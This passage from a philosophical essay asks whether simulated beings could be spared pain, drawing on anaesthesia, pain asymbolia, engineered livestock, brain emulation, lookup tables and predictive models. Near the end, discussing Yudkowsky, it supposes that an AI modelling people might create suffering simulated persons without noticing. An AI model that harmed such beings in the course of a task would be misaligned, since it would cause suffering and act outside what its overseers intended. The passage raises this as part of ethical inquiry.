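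The rival view is that most of the harm comes afterwards. Its supporters can point to patients who remember being awake during surgery. Some develop post-traumatic stress disorder, with years of nightmares and panic that total far more time than the operation. According to Pandit, patients in the forearm studies show no such trauma. A brief episode that leaves no memory, fear or change in the patient's life might seem too small to worry about compared with one that causes years of distress.

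That is a sound argument for preventing the memory. An anaesthetist who discovers too late that a patient is awake should certainly stop the pain, and may help her greatly by also preventing her from remembering it. In *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics*, Savulescu asks whether doctors should discuss this possibility with patients before surgery, so that they can say whether they would want an amnesic drug. A patient too weak for a full dose of anaesthetic might well say yes. But the argument shows only that amnesia removes a large additional harm, not that the pain itself was harmless. When the agony is long and has no later effects, it may be nearly all the harm there is.

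An operation can also have later effects on a patient who forgets it. Small babies keep no lasting memories of events, and for much of the twentieth century many surgeons operated on them with a paralysing drug and little or no pain relief. This was close to Dennett's mixture, except that the babies forgot without the second drug. In a 1987 trial by Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues, premature babies having an operation on a blood vessel near the heart all received curare and nitrous oxide, and half also received the painkiller fentanyl. The babies without fentanyl had much stronger stress reactions and more complications afterwards. Ten years later, Anna Taddio and colleagues found that boys circumcised as newborns reacted more strongly to vaccinations at four to six months than uncircumcised boys did. Using an anaesthetic cream during the circumcision reduced the difference.

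Erasing a patient's memory can also wrong her by preventing her from reporting what happened. Savulescu asks whether doctors owe compensation to patients who were awake during surgery. A patient who remembers nothing can't ask for it, and her surgeon has no complaint to learn from. The anaesthesiologist in Dennett's footnote gave scopolamine partly for the staff's own benefit.

The two views can rank the histories of the woman on the icy step differently. If her makers let her feel ten minutes of agony and then replace the memory with one of a painless fall, she suffers but then goes on with her life. If they skip the agony and implant a memory of it, she doesn't suffer on the step but may dread every winter from then on. Someone who counts only lasting effects must prefer the first history, however intense the agony and even if it had lasted ten hours. Someone who counts every felt moment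 will compare the agony with the dread and could reasonably prefer either history, depending on how bad each is and how long it lasts.

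## Pain without suffering in patients, livestock and emulated animals

Morphine, unlike an amnesic drug, seems to stop some patients from minding their pain while they still feel it. If so, when a woman in a simulated world breaks her leg, the makers of that world could let her feel the pain and remove only what makes it bad, without switching off her consciousness. She could still enjoy her breakfast, so she would not be a Vulcan, Chalmers's term for a conscious being that feels nothing pleasant or unpleasant.

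### Patients who feel pain and do not mind it

Dennett discusses this effect, known as reactive dissociation, in the same 1978 paper as his mixture of curare and an amnesic drug. People who take morphine for a pain that has already started often say that it is as intense as ever, but patients who get morphine before the pain starts report no pain at all, although they are not numb. Aspirin doesn't cause reactive dissociation, and people who take it say that the pain has faded or gone. Lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections to the frontal lobes, has a similar effect to morphine taken after the pain starts, and surgeons have used it for pain that nothing else would relieve.

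In Dennett's explanation, pain signals take two routes through the brain. An older pathway low in the brain makes pain awful, and a newer one through the cortex lets people locate and describe it. A lobotomy leaves the older pathway in place but cuts off much of its normal input, which comes from the frontal lobes.

The patients' reports seem to conflict with the everyday idea of pain. Most people think that nobody can be wrong about being in pain, and that pain is awful by nature. A patient who sincerely reports severe pain that doesn't bother her seems to show that one of these beliefs is false. Dennett concluded that the everyday idea is incoherent, which is why he thought nobody could build a computer that fits it. But someone who wants to spare the woman on the icy step doesn't have to decide what to call her state, because it matters only whether the state is bad for her. Patients with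 all levels of education say, in many different words, that their own state is no longer bad for them.

Brain damage can reduce a person's reaction to pain more than morphine does. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with what they called pain asymbolia. In their account, quoted in *Pain suffering and the self* (2024), she hardly reacted when they pricked her, pinched her or struck her with hard objects, and she never tried to get away. Other patients smile or laugh when a doctor pricks them hard enough to draw blood, and some offer another part of the body for the next prick. The condition is rare. Schilder had recorded 11 cases by 1930, according to the German article *Pain asymbolia*, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the total so far at about 30.

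*Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) describes six patients, five of whom had had strokes. Their basic sensation was intact, but they did not pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body. They also ignored threatening gestures, and five of the six ignored spoken threats. They seemed unable to learn to escape or protect themselves, and this did not worry them. According to Times Higher Education's *Relationship problems belie painful truth*, a review of the philosopher Nikola Grahek's book on the subject, such patients can report a searing heat and recognise that it is harming them, but they have no wish to move away.

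Grahek thought that these patients feel real pain that has lost its unpleasantness. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that they have instead lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. The patients' failure to flinch at threatening gestures favours Klein, because a fist that stops short of the face doesn't hurt, so a change in how pain feels can't explain it. Trevor Griffith and Adrian Kind, in *Pain asymbolia is not pain*, deny that the evidence shows the patients are in pain. Duval and Klein (2025) find Griffith and Kind's reasons relatively weak, but add that nobody can settle the matter without first deciding how to classify the condition. There are so few cases that it may stay unsettled for a long time. The woman Schilder and Stengel examined had trouble understanding speech, so what she said about her pain is weak evidence.

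If Klein is right, a simulator who copied asymbolia would remove much more than the unpleasantness of pain, because the woman would also stop caring whether her leg was broken.

### Sensory and affective pain

*Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (Shriver 2009) describes the usual account, in which pain has a sensory side and an affective side. The sensory side is where the pain is, how strong it is, and whether it is sharp, dull or burning. It is associated with activity in the somatosensory cortex, which also handles touch. The affective side is how much the person minds the pain. It is associated with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain.

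The sensory and affective sides of pain can apparently each occur without the other. One patient with damage to the somatosensory cortex reported a vague unpleasant feeling but could not say where it was or what it was like. Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate say they still feel pain but no longer find it unpleasant. In 1997 Pierre Rainville and colleagues used hypnotic suggestion to change a pain's unpleasantness but not its intensity, and activity in the cingulate changed with the unpleasantness. The affective pathway also has more opiate receptors than the sensory one, which fits what patients on morphine report.

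One patient is hard to reconcile with this account. He had lost most of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala (another region involved in emotion) on both sides of his brain, yet pain still distressed him. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes his case and reviews earlier studies of the insula. Nobody has replicated the finding that insula damage causes asymbolia, and in Berthier's patients the damage often extended into neighbouring areas. Other patients with a damaged insula have become less or more sensitive to pain, and a few have developed new pain. A little surviving tissue might explain this man's distress, but more probably several parts of the brain can make pain unpleasant. If so, anyone who wants to remove the unpleasantness would have to find all of them.

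### Silencing affective pain in animals

Animals can't say whether a pain bothers them, so researchers compare two kinds of behaviour. The first is withdrawal, measured for example by how hard a filament has to press on a paw before the animal pulls it away. This can be a spinal reflex. The second is learned avoidance, which suggests that the animal minded the pain. As *Behavioral assessment of pain in rodents* (2026) explains, an animal that has been in pain in one chamber will later stay out of it, and one that has had relief there will come back.

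*Electroacupuncture inhibited carrageenan-induced pain aversion by activating GABAergic neurons in the ACC* (2024) provides the clearest recent support for a split between pain and suffering. The researchers destroyed neurons in the anterior cingulate of mice and a week later injected carrageenan, which causes painful inflammation. Mice with and without the damage became equally sensitive to touch, but only the intact mice significantly avoided the chamber they associated with the pain. Scientific American reported that Gregory Corder and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern after silencing certain cells in the amygdala. Those mice pulled their paws away but made no effort to avoid the place where they had been hurt.

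In three other recent experiments, the two sides of pain changed together. *Gustatory thalamic neurons mediate aversive behaviors* (2025) describes using tetanus toxin to silence neurons in the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain. *Role of PBN‐CeA Circuit in Paclitaxel‐Induced Neuropathic Pain and Negative Emotions* (2026) describes using light to silence a path from the parabrachial area, in the brainstem, to the amygdala in rats with nerve pain from a chemotherapy drug. *The medial orbitofrontal cortex mediates neuropathic pain and anxiodepressive-like behaviors* (2026) reports a similar experiment on mice with injured nerves. *Two parallel lateral hypothalamic GABAergic projections differentially modulate pain and anxiety* (2026) reports the opposite split from the one in the cingulate, with weaker withdrawal but no clear change in emotional behaviour.

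| What the researchers destroyed or silenced | Withdrawal from touch or heat | Emotional behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate (mice) | Unchanged | Avoidance of the painful chamber disappeared |
| Neurons in the thalamus (mice) | Weaker | Fewer attempts to escape from heat |
| Path from the parabrachial area to the amygdala (rats) | Weaker | Less anxiety |
| Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (mice) | Weaker | Less anxiety and fewer signs of depression |
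| Path from the hypothalamus to the parabrachial area (mice) | Weaker | No clear change |

The last row is uncertain because the groups had only seven to nine mice each and two of the measures in one anxiety test narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger experiment might have found an effect. The mixed results also don't show that the two sides are inseparable. The orbitofrontal cortex affected pain and mood through two distinct pathways, and a more precise intervention might change only one of them. An imprecise one could do harm, since in *A molecularly defined basalo-prefrontal-thalamic circuit regulates sensory and affective dimensions of pain* (2026), silencing a group of prefrontal neurons made male mice more sensitive to touch and heat.

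### Shriver's livestock

Shriver proposed using genetics to produce farm animals that can't suffer from pain, or suffer less from it. He would prefer people to stop eating factory-farmed meat, but he saw little sign that they would. Annual meat consumption in the United States had risen from 190 pounds per person in 1975 to 222 pounds in 2007. If factory farming is going to continue, he argued, farmers should replace their current animals with these.

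He had two candidates. Feng Wei and colleagues bred mice without two enzymes, AC1 and AC8, that help strengthen connections in the anterior cingulate after an injury. These mice reacted normally to heat and pressure, but after an injection of formalin, an irritant, they licked the sore paw much less over the following hours. Injecting the cingulate with a chemical that partly makes up for the missing enzymes brought the licking back. A second group bred mice without a peptide called P311. These mice also reacted normally to heat and pressure, but they did not learn to avoid a place where they had been given formalin.

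Removing AC1 and AC8 would reduce a pig's lasting ache from a damaged joint but not its pain from a botched slaughter. Removing P311 might make all pain less unpleasant, if the gene works in pigs as it does in mice, which nobody had tested.

One objection is that pain protects animals. *Painless meat*, a blog post on the proposal, quotes a report about six Pakistani children who had never felt pain because of a genetic mutation, and who all had cuts and bruises. Shriver's animals would be better off than these children because they would still pull away from whatever was hurting them, but he accepts that they might not learn to avoid it next time. He replies that a sow in a narrow pen has little opportunity to injure herself, and that farmers could take extra precautions. *Painless Meat and Anthropomorphic Objections* (2009) goes further, arguing that an injury an animal doesn't mind is not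 bad for it, because an animal's welfare consists only of pleasure and suffering. That may be true of a bruise, but an infected wound that nobody notices could still shorten a life the animal was enjoying.

In *Knock out meat* (2009), the philosopher Jean Kazez doubts that the hurt of pain lies entirely in the affective pathway. If some of it lies in the sensory pathway, the engineered animals would still hurt. The man who minded pain without most of his cingulate and insula strengthens her doubt, though the remaining unpleasantness could have come from anywhere in his brain.

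The tests on mice can't settle whether the suffering itself disappears, because they measure behaviour after the pain. A mouse that suffered but kept no bad memory of it would walk back into the chamber as calmly as one that never suffered, much as a patient who squeezed the anaesthetist's hand wakes up with no complaint. General forgetfulness is probably not the explanation. According to *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions* (2026), rats that had lost certain cells in the cingulate no longer sought out a place where they had had pain relief, but they still learned to prefer a place where they had had cocaine, so they could still remember a good place. The best evidence that the suffering itself disappears is still what human patients say while they are in pain.

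If the suffering remained and only its signs disappeared, the animals could end up worse off. Shriver worried that people would handle them more carelessly or cruelly. In *Knock out meat continued* (2009), Kazez argues that Shriver should have worried more, since even workers who know that the animals still feel some pain will probably be rougher with them because they feel less. Suppose the workers cause twice as many injuries. If the engineering removes 80% of the suffering from each injury, total suffering still falls by 60%. If it removes only the signs, total suffering doubles. On these invented figures, the engineering reduces expected suffering only if it has more than a 62.5% chance of working.

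Some people object that the animals have rights, which farmers would violate whether or not the animals suffered. Shriver answers that violating their rights without making them suffer is better than doing both. This is a good reply to anyone who agrees that factory farming will continue, but it gives no reason to think that factory farming without suffering would be acceptable.

### Sandberg's virtual painkillers

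The engineering would be much easier in emulated animals. A whole brain emulation copies a nervous system into software, and scientists might one day experiment on an emulated rat instead of a living one. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of such animals by analogy with real ones. If pinching a rat's tail is cruel, people should assume that pinching an emulated rat's tail is cruel too, unless they have evidence that the emulation feels nothing. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he gives one example of such evidence, which is electrical activity quite unlike the real animal's.

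In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or building them without pain systems. He told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers could be far better than real drugs, because a programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. This would remove both the sensory and affective sides of pain, so the rat would be more like the Pakistani children than like a patient on morphine. A programmer could also silence only the affective circuits before the pinch, restore them afterwards and repeat the procedure exactly, which no surgeon can do.

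With the painkiller, the emulation no longer behaves like a rat. Anyone testing a new drug for arthritis needs an animal whose joints hurt. Pain also affects behaviour not obviously connected with it. In *Calcitonin Gene‐Related Peptide (CGRP)‐Expressing Neurons in the External Lateral Parabrachial Area* (2025), mice lost almost no sleep to a painful stimulus after the researchers silenced a small group of neurons in the brainstem. An emulated mouse with the same neurons silenced would sleep too well, and a scientist who used it to study sleep after surgery would get the wrong answer. The painkiller might make no difference to an experiment on how mice recognise smells, so scientists could use it whenever their question has nothing to do with pain, stress or sleep.

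An emulated rat without pain could still suffer from fear, or from boredom in an empty environment, and a flawed brain scan could leave it with damage that no living rat has. Sandberg thinks that philosophers will get useful evidence only when they can ask an emulated human whether it is in pain. Its answer would be better evidence than a mouse's choice of chamber, provided that nobody had altered the parts of the emulation that produce answers.

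### How much ordinary behaviour would survive

If the makers of the simulated city gave the woman a virtual dose of morphine just after she slipped, she could still tell the ambulance crew which leg was broken and that the pain was sharp, but she would probably not scream, and would not tell her sister it was the worst agony of her life. If they gave her pain asymbolia instead, she might laugh and try to walk home.

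The makers could force the missing behaviour on her, but she would be awake and hear herself scream about a pain that didn't bother her. To stop her from wondering why, they would have to make her believe the pain was unbearable, long for it to end and dread being moved. For a functionalist, a state that does all this is already very close to agony. Turchin's switch avoids the problem because nobody is there to be puzzled, so it suits a simulated world where the screaming has to continue, while a painkiller suits one where it doesn't.

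Even in a gentler world, a permanent painkiller could be dangerous. Someone who never minded pain might pull her hand off a hot pan, then pick the pan up again a minute later. The effects could also extend beyond pain. Shriver mentions experiments in which mother mammals stopped responding to the cries of their young after losing the anterior cingulate. He suggests this as a possible mercy for dairy cows, whose calves farmers take away, but a simulated mother who ignored her baby's cries would put the baby in serious danger.

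The makers would lose much less by removing only pain that is no longer useful. Some animal research is heading this way. *Deconstruction of a spino-brain-spinal cord circuit drives chronic mechanical pain* (2025) traces a loop from a mouse's spinal cord to the cortex and back. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that blocking the loop at any point ended the oversensitivity that follows an injury and restored normal responses to pain, and that the loop had little effect on everyday pain in healthy mice.

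The simulated woman's makers could let her leg hurt for the first hour, so that she stays still and calls for help, and then remove the unpleasantness of the pain for the rest of the six weeks it takes to heal. If the leg would otherwise have hurt the whole time, this would spare her 1,007 of 1,008 hours of suffering. Her sister might notice that she slept well, never complained, and needed reminding to keep her weight off the leg.

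## Recordings, lookup tables and predictions in place of a sufferer

Under a virtual painkiller, the woman on the icy step may not scream. If her makers want the accident to go just as it would have without the painkiller, they have to get her cries, words and memories from something other than a mind in agony. A computational shortcut produces a result without the work normally needed to get it. In this case, the shortcut would have to produce everything that follows from the broken leg without running whatever process would feel the pain.

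| Method | What the machine computes during the accident | What someone computed earlier | Where experience could occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay a stored run | Almost nothing, since it copies recorded steps | The whole episode, once | In the original run |
| Look up replies in a giant table | One search per reply | A reply to everything anyone might say | In whatever filled in the table |
| Predict her with a coarser model | A simplified version of her | Whatever it took to build the model | In the model, if it is detailed enough |
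| Have a language model write her reports | The next words she would say | The model's training on human writing | In the people who wrote the text, and possibly in the model |

### Replaying a stored run

Suppose the makers once ran the whole accident, including the agony, and stored every step. When they need the same scene in a second copy of the city, they play the recording. If nobody feels a replay, they can show the accident any number of times without causing any agony beyond that of the first run.

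Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, tests this idea with an imagined machine. He starts with Klara, a clockwork computer that stores its data in a row of water troughs, where a full trough means 1 and an empty one means 0. Klara runs a program that, according to computational theories of consciousness, produces a toothache. Maudlin puts the troughs in the order Klara visits them, and where it visits the same trough twice, he uses two troughs linked by a pipe. He then replaces Klara with an arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying exactly the troughs Klara would have.

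The arm is a replay that would do the same thing whatever the troughs contained. Maudlin argues that it therefore processes no information, and so cannot have a toothache on a computational theory. Kanai and Ma also hold that matching one recorded run is not enough, since a machine carries out a computation only if it would respond correctly to other inputs too. If a paramedic in the city gave the woman an injection that she had not received in the original run, a running simulation of her would calm down, but the recording would go on screaming.

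Maudlin then attaches a float to each trough and chains it to a block that holds a copy of Klara at the corresponding step. If a trough holds something unexpected, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy takes over from the arm. The complete machine, which he calls Olympia, responds correctly to any input, so it is running the program and ought to have the toothache. But when every trough holds what it should, no float moves, the copies of Klara stand still, and only the arm does anything, as before. If the chains rusted over many runs, the toothache would have to vanish once they became too weak to pull out a block, even though nothing had ever pulled on them.

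Maudlin finds this incredible and concludes that running the right program can't be enough for consciousness, and that what a system physically does at the time must also matter. He does not conclude that a silicon brain would feel nothing. Hardcastle replies in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness is still possible.

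Someone could also resolve the puzzle by accepting that Olympia has a toothache and that the idle machinery makes no difference, and inferring that the arm on its own has a toothache too. Makers would then cause pain every time they replayed the accident. This is hard to believe of a hose on a moving arm, but replays can copy much more than that. Arnold Zuboff imagined cutting the connections between a brain's neurons and giving each neuron a cartridge that makes it fire exactly when it would have fired anyway. The neurons would fire as they did during the agony, but none would affect any other. Maudlin answers that the neurons' effects on one another are part of the pattern that matters, and the cartridges remove them. That seems right, but careful makers should store only the sound of the scream and the movements of the body, as a film does.

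The line between computing and copying can also be blurry. *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) describes a computer that stamps each step of its work into sand as a row of symbols and erases nothing. On a second pass, it first gets ready to copy the next symbol from the old rows, then calculates what the symbol should be and finds the right stamp already in place. Without this calculation, the sand would look the same. Anyone who thinks the second pass is felt but mere copying isn't has to say that the feeling depends on a calculation that doesn't affect the result.

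### Whether a second run adds suffering

The makers might run the accident again instead of replaying a recording of it. The second agony would be identical to the first, and it may seem unclear whether it adds anything. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) defends what he calls Duplication, the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences, over Unification, the view that they share one.

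Bostrom's ethical argument is that, under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would cause no additional pain. If the universe is infinite, as it may well be, every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already, so under Unification nobody could ever cause any pain at all. Unification also implies that someone's brain could stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a series of states that another brain went through millions of years ago. Bostrom mostly discusses copies that exist at the same time, but this example applies equally to a simulation run twice.

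If Bostrom is right, it matters a great deal whether the makers replay a simulation or re-run it, even though nobody in any of the cities could tell the difference. If they run ten minutes of agony once and replay it 1,000 times, the total is still ten minutes of suffering, assuming that replays are unfelt. If they re-run it 1,000 times after the first run, the total is 10,010 minutes, or almost seven days.

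Bostrom also argues that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. He imagines a computer with unreliable parts that, by luck, gets every step of a conscious program right. Perfectly reliable parts would produce one full experience, and parts that behaved at random would produce none. He thinks it would be arbitrary for the experience to disappear at some exact level of reliability in between, so the amount of experience must fall gradually. On his view, if the experience were a pain, there would be less of it in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have the same headache, but it would feel just as intense.

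This weakens Chalmers's fading qualia argument, because if only the quantity of someone's experience fades, she has nothing to notice. In theory, the makers could use this to reduce the woman's agony without changing anything she says. In practice, if each operation is right 99% of the time, a run of only 1,000 operations will be free of errors about once in 23,000 attempts, and simulating a person would take vastly more operations.

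### A table of every possible reply

A recording can't respond when somebody in the city says something new. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could, because it stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that start with that sentence, picks one and prints its next line. It then repeats the search with the whole conversation so far. Until the conversation reaches the maximum length, nobody could tell from the replies that the machine wasn't a person.

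Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. An actor who fakes pain has a mind and might be suffering for some other reason, whereas the lookup table would output reports of agony with no mind behind them.

The table, however, is far too big to store. Suppose the woman and the ambulance crew use only 1,000 different words between them. A conversation of n words can then go in 1,000ⁿ ways, so 27 words already allow 10⁸¹ possibilities, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but leaving it out doesn't help much. If only ten words make sense at each point, there are 10ⁿ sensible conversations, and the table needs more entries than there are atoms at 81 words, or about half a minute of talk. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses a vocabulary of 10,000 words with no such restriction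 and puts the number of entries for a 100-word conversation at 10⁴⁰⁰. The table is still finite, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) stresses, so philosophers can discuss it as a possibility in principle.

Using such a table would probably hurt nobody. Kanai and Ma concede that their earlier theory, which was based only on a system's inputs and outputs, could not distinguish a table from a brain that gives the same answers. They now think that a theory of consciousness has to consider what happens inside the system. Interfering with a brain mid-thought changes what it does next, while a table does nothing between question and answer except search. *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) proposes a measure of consciousness that, for a table, equals the amount of output it produces in a given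 time divided by the amount it stores. This falls towards zero as the table grows. The result is plausible, but it is unclear why storing millions of unused replies should affect whether anyone feels pain.

Filling in the table could cause suffering even if using it does not. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) says the obvious way to get the right table is to take a detailed specification of a human brain and work out its response to every possible input. That would create unimaginable numbers of people, "some of them in extreme pain", and most of them mad, because what they sensed would have no connection with what they did. Yudkowsky compares the finished table to a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness because there is a conscious person at the other end. He thinks that a table picked out by pure luck would not be conscious. Nobody need have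 suffered to make such a table.

The makers can't count on that much luck. To spare the woman half a minute of agony with a lookup table, they would first have to run her through about 10⁸¹ versions of it. If they knew exactly what the ambulance crew would say, the table would need only one conversation, which would make it a recording. Otherwise they would have to work out her replies as the conversation went along, which means predicting her.

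### Predicting her with a simpler model

Anyone can guess that a person who slips on ice and breaks a leg will cry out, and a program could do the same with one line of code. It takes a much better model to predict which words she will use, or whether she will forgive the neighbour who didn't clear the ice.

In *Nonperson Predicates*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky warns that an AI trying to predict people accurately might create people by accident. He compares such prediction to the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers found by modelling the motion of Uranus moment by moment and noticing that the real Uranus was drifting off course. The most accurate model of a person may also have to follow her moment by moment. If asked whether it was conscious, such a model would say yes for much the same reasons as she does. Making the model more abstract or using probabilities might not prevent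 this, since its parts would still act on one another.

Prediction could cause more suffering than it prevents. To find out how the woman would react, the makers might test 1,000 models and keep the most accurate. If each model was detailed enough to feel the same ten minutes of agony, the makers would have caused 1,000 times as much suffering as they avoided.

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a nonperson predicate, a test that returns 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else, so a result of 0 guarantees that a model is not a person. A test that always returns 1 fits this definition but would never approve a model, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had nothing better. The makers would also need to change the test so that it returns 0 only if nothing in the model can suffer, because a simulated rat is not a person but may still feel pain. The one-line program should pass this test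 easily, but it is much less clear whether anything that could predict the woman's half of a long conversation would.

In the comments on the post, a reader pointed out that the AI could keep any hypothesis about a person and reason about it in other ways, as long as it didn't work out the consequences by running the model. Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was important. So the makers could estimate how likely the woman is to panic from how similar people have behaved, without simulating her panicking.

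Another commenter noted that people advise authors to be cruel to their characters, and wondered whether a character in a writer's head could be detailed enough to matter. It probably couldn't, because a writer has only her own brain to imagine with, and she would presumably notice if it were producing anything close to the agony of a broken leg. But an AI with far more computing power than it needs for its own thinking might not notice what was happening inside one of its models.

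### Having a language model write the reports

A program needs much less to convince other people than to predict one particular person. Block describes a program of about 200 lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1960s, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

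A modern language model is far better at this. It learns to predict the next words in an enormous collection of human writing, which includes many accounts of broken legs. When the woman falls, the makers could give the model a description of her and the accident, and it would write what she tells the ambulance crew.

The people who wrote those accounts were in pain, but they would have felt it whether or not anyone trained a model on their writing. That is a big advantage over a lookup table, whose makers might have to cause new agony to fill it. Yudkowsky had made a related point about chatbots in *GAZP vs. GLUT*. If a program remixes what people have written about consciousness, we can explain why it sounds conscious by pointing to those people, and the program need not be conscious itself.

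The language model might still be conscious, but that wouldn't mean it was in pain whenever it wrote about pain, any more than a novelist is. There is more reason to worry if the makers want it to predict exactly what this woman would say. A model that does this well enough may have to keep track of something like her fear and pain, and we would then have to ask whether it suffers, as we would with any other detailed model of her.

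The makers also need more than reports, because something else would have to write the memory into the woman's simulated brain. This method works better for bystanders who say a few words and then leave the story.

### The djinn's search for an easier way to cause suffering

In Anthony Aguirre's story *A simulacrum of revenge*, a djinn tries to make a human suffer over and over again, believing that computing someone's suffering is as good as causing it. But each time it finds an easier way to do the computation, it becomes less sure that anyone is suffering. A method that computes suffering without anyone feeling it would defeat the djinn's purpose, but it is what kinder makers of simulated worlds would want.

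The djinn begins by simulating the matter in the human's brain with classical physics and adding some pain. It then switches to quantum mechanics, worried that classical physics may leave something out. It writes down a quantum state for the human and the surroundings and uses the Schrödinger equation to compute how that state changes, one small step at a time. The state keeps branching into possible outcomes, and the djinn regularly picks one branch and discards the rest. If computers can support experience at all, the human probably suffers in both simulations, because each simulated moment produces the next, much as in a brain.

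The djinn has no good rule for when to discard branches, so it decides to keep them all. It is pleased, since many versions of the human now suffer in different ways. These versions aren't identical, so even someone who accepts Unification could count them separately.

Its next improvement is to stop computing one step at a time. It rewrites the starting state as a sum of states with definite energies, each of which changes very simply:

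state at time t = sum over n of cₙ × e^(−iEₙt/ħ) × (energy state n)

Here cₙ is the weight of each energy state at the start, Eₙ is its energy and ħ is a constant of nature. Only the middle factor depends on time, and it turns at a steady rate, like the hand of a clock. To find the human's state ten minutes from now, the djinn turns each factor by the right amount and adds up the terms, without having to compute the states in between.

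The suffering probably stops here. The human's state one second before noon no longer causes the state at noon. The djinn calculates each state separately from the same list of energies and weights, and would get the same result for noon if it had never calculated the earlier state. If pain requires one moment to bring about the next, as Maudlin's emphasis on active causal connections suggests, the djinn is now producing perfectly accurate descriptions of agony that nobody feels.

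The djinn itself starts to worry only when it asks how many moments to compute. It could compute one every nanosecond or one every minute, and it wonders whether a tenth as many moments would mean a tenth as much suffering. If each computed moment added its own bit of pain, ten minutes of agony would contain ten bits at one moment per minute and 600 billion at one per nanosecond. The djinn could then multiply the suffering by 60 billion without changing the ten minutes it was describing, which is a good reason to doubt that isolated moments add up this way.

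The djinn next wonders whether the suffering began earlier, when it worked out the energy states, or perhaps a step or two before it finished. But working them out only describes the same situation in different terms, so perhaps the suffering began as soon as the djinn chose the starting state and the equation, before it computed anything. Then it accidentally imagines a slightly different starting state, in which the human is extremely happy, and is horrified that it may have created a great deal of happiness.

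If that were possible, anyone could create agony or bliss by thinking of the right equation. The djinn wrongly assumes that mathematically equivalent methods must have the same effects. A machine does different things to reach the same answers by each method, so on any view that ties experience to what the machine does, one method can hurt someone when the other doesn't.

The jump through time doesn't save any work, either. If a quantum state takes D numbers to describe, finding all the energy states takes about D³ operations by standard methods, while an ordinary time step takes at most about D². The jump therefore saves work only if the djinn would otherwise have needed more than about D steps, and in the story D is a 1 followed by more than 10²⁹ zeros. The djinn can still make the jump because part of its computer can do infinitely many calculations in a finite time, but the makers of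 a simulated city presumably couldn't.

### When there is no faster route

Some calculations have shortcuts. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, a person can do 999 additions, or multiply 1,000 by 1,001 and halve the result. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in the 1980s that many processes have no such shortcut. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less work than going through it step by step. One of his examples is a row of black and white cells, in which a simple rule sets each cell's next colour based only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Under some rules the pattern looks random, and Wolfram thinks that finding the pattern after a million steps requires working through more or less all of them.

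In *Natural evil*, Dainton applies this idea to people who create worlds. He thinks it may well be impossible for anyone who isn't omniscient to predict how a complex system will behave over a long time, especially if it contains living things. The makers of a planet would have to build it, in a computer or out of matter, and watch to see how their design turns out. If the same is true of the woman's accident, and the makers want to know exactly what she would have gone on to say and do, they have to run all of it, including her pain.

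Nobody has shown that a person's reaction to an injury is irreducible, and parts of it, such as the scream, are easy to predict. Even if all of it is irreducible, that only sets a minimum on how much work the makers must do, without restricting how they organise it. For example, the djinn's jump takes far more work than an ordinary run, but none of the moments it computes causes the next. Once the makers have run the accident in full, they can also replay it as often as they like.

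Even a full run of a simulation might not be conscious. Wolfram's cellular automata may be computationally irreducible, but they presumably feel nothing. A simulated person would also feel nothing if computers can't support experience.

Irreducibility also doesn't rule out an adequate approximation. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a particular street a month from now, but they can easily generate a month of realistic weather. An approximation wouldn't be enough for Turchin's AI, because it is meant to bring back particular people. But the makers of an invented city have no original to match, so they only need a simulated broken leg to be believable.

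## Whether zombies and Vulcans have moral standing

A recording of a scream has no interests for anyone to respect. The case is less clear for a stand-in that answers the ambulance crew's questions, begs them not to move its leg and plans how to get to work on crutches. Even if it feels none of this, the makers may owe it something. If they do, replacing the woman with it would not free them from all blame.

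In *Reality+*, Chalmers (2022) imagines an intelligence agency that simulates human beings to find out how they react to torture. He thinks this would be horrific if the simulated people were conscious, but perhaps acceptable if they felt nothing. Its acceptability in the second case depends on whether anything besides consciousness can give a being moral status. Chalmers approaches this question through trolley problems, in which someone has to choose whom a runaway trolley will kill.

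### One human or five zombies

Chalmers asks people to imagine a trolley heading for a conscious human, which the driver can switch to a track with five zombies on it. He asks them to ignore whether the zombies are useful to anyone. In polls he has taken, most people would switch tracks and kill the zombies, while a few think zombies count for as much as humans. He gives no figures for these polls.

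The majority's answer supports the weak conclusion that consciousness matters, but not the strong one that a being without consciousness doesn't count at all, so there is never a reason to spare it for its own sake. Suppose a human counts for 1, a zombie counts for z, and these weights can be added together. Killing the five zombies is the better choice whenever 5z is less than 1, so someone could make that choice and still think a zombie counts for a tenth as much as a human.

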